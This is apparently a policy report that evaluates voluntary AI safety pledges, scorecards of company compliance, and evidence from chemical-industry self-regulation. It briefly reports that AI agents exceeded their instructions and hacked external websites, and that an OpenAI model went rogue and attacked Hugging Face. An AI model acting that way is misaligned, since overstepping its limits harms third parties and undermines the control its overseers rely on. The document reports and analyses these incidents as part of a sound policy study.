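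The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it is investigating OpenAI again, along with Anthropic and other AI companies. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) gives as background the companies' recent disclosures that their AI agents had exceeded instructions and hacked external websites. It doesn't mention CAIDP. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by CBS News and ABC News, says the investigation began in the summer and concerns alleged unfair or deceptive acts, the legal standard CAIDP invoked in 2023. Washenko's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (2026) reports that the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Safety incidents seem to have done more to prompt this investigation than anything CAIDP filed.

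### CAIDP's position since 2024

CAIDP has continued to favour binding law over voluntary pledges. In May 2025 it asked the National Association of Attorneys General to oppose federal legislation that would override state AI laws. In July 2026 it joined other experts in a court brief defending a California law that requires developers to publish information about the data they use to train generative AI. CAIDP's leaders had complained about a lack of such disclosure in March 2023, when they objected that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 said little about the model's training data.

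CAIDP has made no known public statement on the 2026 Accord. Its earlier arguments suggest it would welcome the external auditor, since the lack of independent assessment was central to its complaint about OpenAI. It would probably object that the arrangement offers nothing to someone with a grievance about an AI decision.

### EPIC and the civil rights groups

The critic closest to CAIDP is the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which Rotenberg led before founding CAIDP. EPIC published *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) three days after the announcement. In it, deputy director Caitriona Fitzgerald called for "meaningful, enforceable guardrails" to protect privacy and civil rights.

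Both groups want enforceable rights, but EPIC has developed a better answer to the problem of harm outside the developer's own products. In its own complaint to the FTC, *In re OpenAI* (2024), EPIC accuses OpenAI of engaging in unfair and deceptive practices and of giving other companies the means to do the same. It says OpenAI provides those means through its API, which lets other businesses build on its models, and through its store for customised chatbots. If the FTC accepted that theory, a developer could no longer answer every complaint about a customer's product by saying that somebody else built it.

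EPIC also asked for tougher remedies, including the deletion of material and disgorgement, which means giving up what a company gained by breaking the law. The FTC has used similar remedies before, as in a March 2022 settlement that required a company to destroy children's data it had improperly collected and any algorithms derived from that data. Losing a model would be a serious penalty for any AI developer, and no pledge contains anything comparable.

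The weakness in EPIC's approach is that it relies on an agency that can choose not to act, as CAIDP's experience shows. Some civil rights groups focus more on the states. In *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Damon Hewitt argues that state law is critical to holding technology companies accountable. The collection also covers automated hiring, disability, immigration surveillance, voting, and the effects of data centres on housing and health. Most of these subjects have little to do with the cyberattacks and biological weapons that dominate the companies' recent pledges.

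### The safety coalition

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding federal standards on advanced AI. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology. Neither CAIDP nor EPIC signed.

The coalition worries mainly about catastrophe. It argued that whistleblowers' accounts and the summer's incidents involving AI agents showed that the most advanced systems pose catastrophic and possibly existential risks. It gave voluntary agreements some credit for making AI development more visible, but said they go only as far as the companies allow. It wanted the government to set mandatory standards, independent auditors to examine models before deployment, and the states to keep the power to add their own rules.

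Much of this would suit CAIDP, especially mandatory independent assessment. But catastrophes and violations of individual rights call for different safeguards. Compensation is useless against a catastrophe, so a regulator has to be able to stop a dangerous model in advance. Tests before release cannot foresee every wrongful rejection for a job or a loan, and the applicant mostly needs an explanation and an appeal afterwards. Congress could therefore enact all the coalition's minimum safeguards and still leave most of CAIDP's concerns about rights unaddressed. The coalition also listed further measures that it said deserved attention, including protection for whistleblowers and for children who use chatbots, but it did not mention discrimination or a right to an explanation.

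The Accord followed thirteen days later. It adopted the idea of an external auditor but left out the obligation, which was the part the coalition cared about most.

Public Citizen had already rejected voluntary approaches more bluntly. After an OpenAI model went rogue and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX and Palantir, announced a voluntary safety alliance. In Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work*, J.B. Branch responded that the incident should "permanently put to rest the illusion" that such initiatives can replace government. One incident doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The attack shows that a company's own controls failed, but regulated industries have accidents too, and Branch would need a reason to think a mandatory rule would have prevented this one.

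### The incumbency objection

Hugging Face reportedly defended itself by running an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. This supports the case of another group of critics, who suspect that the campaign for AI safety will mainly benefit the companies leading it. In *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, Hallas (2026) reports their warning that the campaign is designed to sideline American companies that favour more open models. Aidan Gomez similarly accuses the leading companies of forming a "cartel".

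The objection doesn't depend on whether anyone designed the campaign for this purpose, which is hard to show. Audits and testing teams cost roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so they burden small firms more. Some safeguards also assume that the developer keeps control of the model. The Accord, for example, asks companies to monitor their models after release, which a developer can't fully do once others have downloaded the weights. If such practices become the standard for responsible AI, even careful open developers may fail to meet it.

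The stronger version of the objection is open to doubt. The largest companies disagree among themselves, and Mark Zuckerberg, for example, reportedly opposed the standards body. A safety rule can also be a good one even if a company profits from it. The critics' case would be much stronger if they could identify requirements that burdened open or small developers without reducing any identifiable risk.

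A voluntary pledge does little direct harm to competitors, who can decline to sign unless governments or large customers insist on it. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the binding rules that the other critics want. The safety coalition can largely address it by exempting weaker models, since it is concerned with the most advanced ones. CAIDP and EPIC can't use a similar exemption, because a small company's hiring software can discriminate just as badly as a large company's.

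## Whether companies have kept their pledges

The critics' complaints about what pledges leave out apply whether or not companies have kept their pledges. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether they have, because a company can honour a promise without telling anyone, or publish a good deal about a promise it honours only in part. Most assessments so far measure what a company has made public and treat that as evidence of what it has done.

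For some promises, disclosing information and keeping the promise are nearly the same. The sixth White House commitment requires companies to publish reports, so a company broke it if it published nothing about a model the commitment covers. But the third requires companies to guard model weights, and a company that has published nothing about its security may still have very good security.

### Scoring the White House commitments

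Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories of the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They used only documents that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. The journalists' 2024 survey relied instead on replies from the first signatories.

The study used the White House's own wording to split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, then gave each of the 16 companies a 1 or a 0 on each indicator, for a total of 480 scores. A 1 means the study found a company document that adequately showed the company had done what the indicator describes. A 0 means it found no evidence or too little.

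One of the 30 tests comes from the promise to limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it". To pass, a company must restrict access to authorised staff who need it for their role, and the restriction must apply specifically to the weights. Wang and colleagues collected each company's main documents and used the AI search service Perplexity to look for any they had missed. Two members of the team then scored each company separately, each giving a source and a quotation.

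OpenAI passed because it had described an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, including model weights. Inflection AI failed because it reported restricting access to data and code but didn't mention weights. Cohere had said that only employees whose role requires it can access its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools. It also failed, because the scorers decided that securing the infrastructure isn't equivalent to securing the weights. If Cohere keeps its weights on that infrastructure, it may well have been keeping the promise, but it scored zero because its documents didn't prove this.

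OpenAI scored highest overall, with 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was about 53% (Wang and colleagues give 52% in the published abstract).

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and Amazon and Meta later joined. Members averaged 74.4% and the other ten companies 40.7%. Membership itself earned points on two indicators about sharing information, but the gap would still be about 30 points without them. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored much higher than those that signed that September (69.0% against 44.6%). Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies' business practices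 fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect what those companies would have done anyway, which is a separate question from whether they complied.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI got credit for covering every danger on the White House's list. |
| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum on safety standards. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got credit for sharing non-public information with the government. |
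| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% | Eleven companies scored zero on the stricter count. |
| Rewarding people who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero. |
| Watermarking | 92% | Eight companies make no audio or images and passed automatically. |
| Public reports | 64% | All 16 described their models' capabilities. Five reported tests for severe dangers. |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection AI showed that they empower a trust and safety team. |
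| Social challenges and education | 35% | No company passed on helping citizens to understand AI. |

The two averages for model weights differ because the scorers treated Palantir in two ways. Palantir doesn't appear to develop frontier models, so in the detailed tables they passed it automatically on all three indicators, which gives an average of 22.9%. In the abstract they counted it as zero, which gives 17% and brings the number of companies that scored zero to eleven. Neither treatment makes much sense for a company with no such weights to guard. Leaving Palantir out gives about 18%.

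Automatic passes matter more for watermarking, where half the companies received one. Inflection AI earned four of its eleven points through automatic passes. The eight companies that do make audio or images still averaged 83.9%, and only Apple scored zero, so most of them seem to have taken this promise seriously. Without any automatic passes, the overall average falls to roughly 50%.

### How far to trust the scores

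Some companies probably scored zero for things they actually do. Google got no credit for storing its weights securely or for detecting insider threats because it had published nothing specific about either for its Gemini models, but it would be surprising if it did neither. Companies have a decent reason to keep quiet about security, since a detailed description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so some disclosure must be possible.

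In other cases, companies passed after doing very little. Cohere got credit for external red-teaming because it took part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event in August 2023. Cohere signed the commitments a month later, and the model it was scored on, Command R+, came out in 2024. The event therefore could not have tested that model, although Cohere had promised that outside experts would test every major release within scope.

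Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who ran the scorecard AI Lab Watch, argued in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often in a weak form. The bug bounty schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta, for example, covered AI but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Wang and colleagues gave all three companies credit for including AI.

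The two assessments contradict each other on OpenAI. Stein-Perlman said in mid-2024 that OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models, while Wang and colleagues gave the company full marks for including them, citing its 2023 announcement. They can't both be right about the same scheme at the same time, and this promise is one of the easiest to check.

A company can also get credit for one step while doing something else that works against it. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organisations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. They note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but they credited any constructive step and didn't try to weigh a company's conduct as a whole.

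The scoring is sometimes stricter than the promise. The bounty commitment lets companies either set up a new scheme or add AI to an existing one, but Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate indicators. Five companies that did only one therefore scored 50% on a promise they had arguably kept. Giving full credit for either option raises the average from 34% to 50%.

Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, but the July pledge covered only models more powerful than any yet released. For Microsoft, they chose Phi-4, a small model that probably fell outside the pledge. Some of Microsoft's zero scores may therefore concern things it never agreed to do.

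The scores also depend on the scorers' judgement. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people who each passed about half the cases at random would agree about half the time, so the scorers' agreement rate was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Some final scores look inconsistent. Meta got no credit for reporting on risks to society because its report covered weapons, hacking and child safety but not fairness or bias. OpenAI got the point for a report on weapons risks and effects on different occupations. OpenAI may have deserved the point on other evidence, but the reason given would not have been enough for Meta.

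Some of these errors overstate compliance and others understate it, so 53% isn't a good estimate of how much the companies complied. The scores are most informative about public reports, because disclosure is what the companies promised there. All sixteen companies described what their models can do, which also helps market them. Only seven described effects on society such as bias, and five gave the results of adversarial testing.

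Even here, a broken promise is hard to identify. Cohere published tests of Command R+ for toxicity and bias but none for severe dangers such as weapons. It may not have run any, which would be hard to reconcile with its promise on red-teaming. Or it may have run them and withheld the results, which the September text allows only where publishing would be irresponsible. But the text also lets a company skip dangers that aren't relevant to its model, and Cohere could say it had done that. These exceptions make the promise difficult to break, which reflects worse on the drafting than on Cohere.

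### The elections accord

The AI Elections Accord should have been easier to check, because one of its eight commitments was to be open with the public. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, assessed the signatories a year after the signing, when there were 27. According to its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the companies had three opportunities to report what they had done. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, the accord's website published progress updates that September, and the Brennan Center asked all 27 for more information in December.

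The Brennan Center rated each company on each commitment as "met", "partly met" or "failure to report/no progress", and marked commitments that didn't fit a company's business as not applicable. Arm, for example, designs processors, so it didn't need a policy on deceptive videos. The Brennan Center labeled the "met" and "partly met" ratings "per self-report" because it accepted the companies' claims without verifying them. When it combined the three rounds, it kept each company's best rating on each commitment, which favors the companies.

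The results were still poor. Although 85% of the companies responded to the senator, fewer than half posted an update on the website, and only twelve responded to the Brennan Center. On average, the reports covered about two-thirds of the commitments. Six companies did all three: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

Many of the answers were too vague to assess. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to attempts at manipulation, without describing any measures, though Google gave the senator details such as a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers. The Brennan Center had asked companies to describe their efforts on each numbered commitment. Amazon (2025), which had signed both the accord and the White House commitments, replied with several paragraphs on its approach to responsible AI, including "extensive in-house testing across a range of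 threat domains". It gave no test results, didn't follow the numbering and never mentioned elections, but it described its watermarks for images and video, which are relevant to the accord's first commitment.

A company that did nothing and a company that did a lot but didn't report it both receive the lowest rating. Marking a company down for silence is fair on the commitment to be open, but on the other commitments the ratings show which companies were willing to account for themselves. The Brennan Center couldn't go further because the accord gave outsiders no right to audit. The Brennan Center also accepted that there was no direct evidence of AI-generated disinformation changing the outcome of a major election. This doesn't prove that the companies kept their promises, since the outcomes might have been the same without the accord.

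### The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework

In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. This is the easiest pledge to check because anyone can look for the documents. When the deadline arrived, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original sixteen signatories had not fully kept the promise, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI.

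Some companies later caught up, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list by a non-profit that tests AI models, shows that twelve of the eventual twenty signatories had published a framework. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as failures too, bringing the total to eight of twenty. That is a high failure rate for a pledge that only required each company to write a document, set its own thresholds and put the result online.

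To keep the promise, a company has to publish a framework and define in it the level of risk it would find intolerable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%.

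The companies didn't promise in Seoul to match the nuclear industry, so the low totals don't mean that they kept only 18% of what they promised. The scores for defining how much risk a company would accept do bear directly on the promise, and every company scored below 25%. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms, and most wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. If a company with such a framework released a dangerous model, an outsider could be unable to tell whether it had broken its own rules.

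Stelling and colleagues make clear that they scored the text of the frameworks, not the companies' conduct, and gave credit for a process without judging its quality. Meta (21%) finished just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%) because Meta's framework made firmer commitments on some points, although other scorecards that look at practice put Google DeepMind well ahead. G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, came third with a framework that SaferAI had helped to write.

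xAI appears to have broken one of its pledges. Its framework promised to share the results of its evaluations, but the company released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the report in which developers usually publish such results. xAI could reply that the framework was still a draft in July, but the final version, which appeared the following month, was about six months overdue.

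### Scorecards that measure something other than promises

The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose July edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators of safety practice. Seven outside experts reviewed public documents and the companies' survey answers, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, and graded each company from A to F in six areas. The institute then averaged the grades. Anthropic got a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. According to the institute's summary, the best grade in any area was a B+ for sharing information, and no company did better than a D+ in "existential safety", which covers preparations for controlling highly advanced AI.

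These grades reflect how safe the reviewers think a company's practices are, so a company that promised little could keep every promise and still fail. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so its lack of a framework lowers its grade but doesn't break a pledge. Mistral did sign, and seventeen months after the deadline the July index was still recommending that it publish a framework. The reviewers also objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. That is a serious complaint, but a company that rewrites a promise and follows the new version is formally complying.

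The institute itself campaigns for binding rules on advanced AI, and it keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. However, its survey can gather information that companies haven't published. Five companies took part for the first time in the previous edition, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures only disclosure. It scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators about the data and computing power behind their models, the models themselves, and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and the effects of their products after release.

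Part of the fall in scores comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the 2025 edition used new indicators, covered new companies and made several of the tests harder. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index also scored considerably higher, and six of the thirteen had not supplied one. But some of the decline reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, one of the top three scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

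The results for IBM and OpenAI show that a company's transparency score is a poor guide to how well it kept its White House promises. IBM scored 95, the highest in the transparency index's history, yet it had scored zero on red-teaming, model weights and bounties in the assessment by Wang and colleagues. OpenAI came first in that assessment but second from last in transparency among the six companies that the index has covered every year. The two projects share authors, including Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, so the contrast isn't due to rival teams with different outlooks. The White House asked for safety tests and security, and a company can do well on those while disclosing almost nothing about its training data.

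### Checking from the inside

None of these assessors could inspect a company's security, read its unpublished test results or interview the staff responsible. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that outside assessment of whether developers follow their safety frameworks was still limited, partly because little information is public and no standard external audit exists.

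*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving outside specialists secure access to non-public information so they can verify companies' safety and security claims. An auditor with that access could settle the question about Cohere's weights by checking who can open the files. The external auditors due under the 2026 Accord might do this, but unless the companies publish the findings, outsiders will still have to judge compliance from what each company chooses to disclose.

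## Whether pledges change what companies do: evidence from other industries

Even an auditor with full access could show only that a company had kept its promises. The company might have done the same things without a pledge, since companies are more likely to sign pledges that ask for what they already do. Rishi Bommasani raised this doubt about the White House commitments in 2024.

The counterfactual effect of a pledge is the difference between what a company did and what it would have done without the pledge. Researchers can't observe what it would have done, so they estimate it, usually by looking at similar companies that didn't sign.

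The AI companies' scores show how easily existing differences between companies can be mistaken for effects of a pledge. The July 2023 signatories scored much higher than the September ones, but seven extra weeks under the pledge can't plausibly explain the gap. The groups differed before they signed, and OpenAI, a July signatory, was already using outside red-teamers.

Suppose ten AI companies promise to let outsiders test their major models before release, and ten others do not. The figures in this table are invented.

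| Share of major models tested by outsiders | Year before the pledge | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| Non-signatories | 20% | 35% | +15 points |

The signatories were 40 points ahead before anyone signed the pledge and 45 points ahead afterward. They improved by 20 points, while non-signatories improved by 15, perhaps because customers had started asking for tests. If the signatories would have improved by 15 points anyway, the pledge accounts for only 5 of the 20 points.

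Economists call this calculation a difference-in-differences. The 5-point estimate is too high if the signatories were already hiring more testers, because they would have improved faster than the others even without the pledge. It is too low if the pledge embarrassed some non-signatories into testing too.

Wang and colleagues scored signatories only once, after they had signed, so their study has no scores from before signing and none for companies that didn't sign. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitment led them to change anything. A company's own account of what it would have done without the commitment is weak evidence, but a dated record of its practices before signing would help a lot.

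### Responsible Care

No published study of the AI pledges makes this kind of comparison, but economists have made it repeatedly for the American chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Many Americans blamed the whole industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergencies, and required every member to adopt it.

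The programme had much in common with the AI pledges. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much, so companies set their own targets. They also assessed their own progress. The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

Members did not always disclose what the programme required. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, called 192 participating facilities with nine questions about policies they were required to make public. According to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, 58% responded, and only 17% of those, about 19 facilities, answered every question.

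In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members had become cleaner. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that American plants above a certain size must file with the government. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

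Dirtier firms were more likely to join. King and Lenox suggest that membership can be a "smoke screen" that makes a careless company look careful and gives it something to point to after an accident. So selection doesn't always make a pledge look more effective than it is, because the firms that sign may be those with the worst records.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, at 0.045 a year on King and Lenox's scale of relative emissions, where annual changes had a standard deviation (typical spread) of about 0.4. When King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test had little power to detect a difference, because it depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. They describe the evidence that members did worse as weak, and are more confident that members did no better.

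The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50%. After 1990 the non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rose by about 2. Without that comparison, the industry total or the members' own progress would probably have made the programme look like a success. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss some of the benefit.

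Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with selection more directly. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, and looked for reasons to join Responsible Care that were unrelated to a given plant's own pollution. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, and if it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too. But the pressure in New Jersey does not directly affect pollution in Louisiana. Using many such differences as instrumental variables, the economists could separate the effect of membership from the effect of being the sort of company that joins.

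On average, membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset about four years of reductions. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it cheaper to clean up another, which is doubtful if a company's engineers share what they learn. The earlier draft, which used a smaller sample, mostly found no difference between members and others in pollution relative to plant size. The evidence that Responsible Care didn't reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution.

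### Fewer accidents, at least early on

The same two economists found a much more favourable result on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same years. Using instrumental variables, they estimated that participation prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3% reduction. When they matched participating plants with non-participating plants that looked similar, the estimate was much smaller, at 0.66 per 100. Even on the smaller estimate, they put the savings at $180 million a year.

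One likely reason the same programme reduced accidents but not pollution is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. A company that already wants fewer explosions can gain a lot from a programme that teaches it how to prevent them.

If this is right, AI pledges should work best where a company suffers from its own failures and can learn from its peers, as with the theft of model weights. They should do least for people outside the company, such as job applicants rejected by a biased model. That would fit CAIDP's complaint that the companies protect their own products better than they protect rights.

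The safety gains may not have lasted. In a 2014 draft, Li, Khanna and Vidovic ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the benefits were limited to the early years, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

### Compulsory outside audits

By 2002 the trade association had accepted that self-assessment wasn't credible enough. It voted to require certification by independent auditors starting in 2005, and every member had to complete an audit by the end of 2007. Critics of voluntary pledges often ask for this reform. Because it applied only to members, economists could compare members with non-members.

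*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared changes in emissions at members' and other firms' plants, covering 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically significant effect of certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same approach for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect. Both studies could have missed a modest benefit but would probably have detected a large one.

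The explanation may be that the standard didn't set a level of emissions. Instead, companies had to show auditors that they had a management system for setting environmental goals and tracking progress (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, an early draft of the emissions study). An auditor could therefore certify a plant that documented ambitious goals but had mediocre results.

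Government rules also covered more of the programme's original activities over time, rising from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002, so there was less for a voluntary code to add.

The external auditors due under the 2026 Accord could face the same problem, because each company sets its own minimum standards. The experience of Responsible Care suggests that hiring an auditor matters less than giving the auditor a demanding standard to apply.

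Evidence from ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that also involves outside audits, is more mixed. Vidovic and colleagues, in their draft, single out two studies as the most systematic, and both found that certified facilities cut emissions more than others. But Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel (2020), in *The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms’ Environmental Strategies*, conclude from the wider literature that certified facilities mostly polluted as much as uncertified ones, or more. Outside audits may help in some settings, but they don't reliably make a weak programme effective.

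### Voluntary programmes in general

Responsible Care may be an unusually bad example. Morgenstern and Pizer's *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs* summarises their 2007 book on seven programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. They conclude that such programmes have a "real but limited effect" and probably cut pollution by no more than 5% from what it would otherwise have been.

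One of the seven cases shows that companies can meet a pledge without improving any faster than they did before. In 1995 German industry promised to cut its fuel consumption by up to 20% from 1987 levels by 2005, and by 2000 most of the participating industries had already done what they promised. But researchers who examined cement, the one industry with long enough records, found that its fuel efficiency had improved at about the same rate as in the previous two decades, according to Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*.

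The 33/50 programme, which the US Environmental Protection Agency launched in 1991, has the highest estimated effect of the seven programmes, at 28%, but it is unclear how much it reduced emissions. Companies agreed to aim for cuts in 17 toxic chemicals of 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, and emissions fell by considerably more. However, the agency measured the cuts from 1988, three years before the programme began, and other laws required some of them. One later study excluded two chemicals that an international treaty already restricted, and found that participants' emissions had risen.

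Two American climate programmes had even smaller effects. Resources for the Future's *The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs* reports that participants in Climate Wise, which asked companies to choose their own ways to cut emissions, spent slightly more on electricity than non-participants for about two years, after which the difference disappeared. Participants in 1605(b), a scheme for reporting greenhouse gas emissions, spent 4–8% less on electricity for at least three years. Neither programme had a clear effect on fuel costs.

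Aragón-Correa and colleagues reviewed the management literature and reached a harsher conclusion: voluntary pressure alone is unlikely to improve environmental performance significantly, whereas mandatory rules usually have a strong effect. Companies that join a programme early do often improve, but they attribute this to the companies' previous records. They cite King and Lenox among the studies in which cleaner firms were more likely to join, although King and Lenox found that dirtier firms were. Which firms are more likely to join seems to vary by programme, so neither pattern can be assumed for AI.

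The comparison with mandatory rules is also limited because enforcement is often weak. The median Environmental Protection Agency fine in 2008 was $2,300. These environmental studies mainly show that progress that looks impressive often shrinks or disappears once researchers add a comparison group, and they don't prove anything about AI.

### When companies follow through

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when companies act on their promises. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to policing themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through, which suggests that a pledge may not reform the worst companies.

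They also found that facilities followed through more often when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. This and King and Lenox's view that self-regulation probably needs explicit sanctions can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because threatening a company to make it sign a commitment is different from penalizing it for breaking one. Companies that sign under pressure may do only the minimum needed to end the pressure, but even those that sign willingly may need someone to check on them later.

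King and Lenox's main example of success is nuclear power. American operators belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects their plants, and the political scientist Joseph Rees credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", backs the institute. The institute has twice given the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

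In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King later said that more effective programmes tend to have impartial evaluation, a way to revise the rules, and discipline from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation.

None of these is enough alone. The chemical industry adopted Responsible Care partly because it expected stricter regulation, but the programme didn't reduce pollution. Outside auditors later checked its members, with little apparent effect. Sanctions may also achieve less than their supporters hope. Denmark gave energy-intensive companies a carbon tax rebate if they agreed to energy audits and made the improvements that would pay for themselves. Companies that didn't follow through had to repay the whole rebate, yet the estimated savings were 2–8%. Across their seven cases, Morgenstern and Pizer found that stronger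 incentives increased participation more than they increased what each participant achieved.

### How far this carries over to AI

The small number of leading AI companies should make self-regulation easier. Responsible Care had about 160 member firms by 1996, while six companies signed the 2026 Accord. In a small group, one or two members may care enough about the industry's reputation to do more than their share, and everyone can see who is shirking. The nuclear institute also had few members, but regulation shielded nuclear operators from much of the competition that AI companies face. A utility could usually close a reactor for repairs without fear that a rival would overtake it with a better product.

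Pledges are also harder to evaluate in small industries. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in their draft that nearly every firm in a concentrated industry tends to join a programme at about the same time, which leaves no comparison group. The nuclear institute, the favourite example of successful self-regulation, has this problem too, so the evidence for its success is weaker than the evidence for the disappointing results in chemicals.

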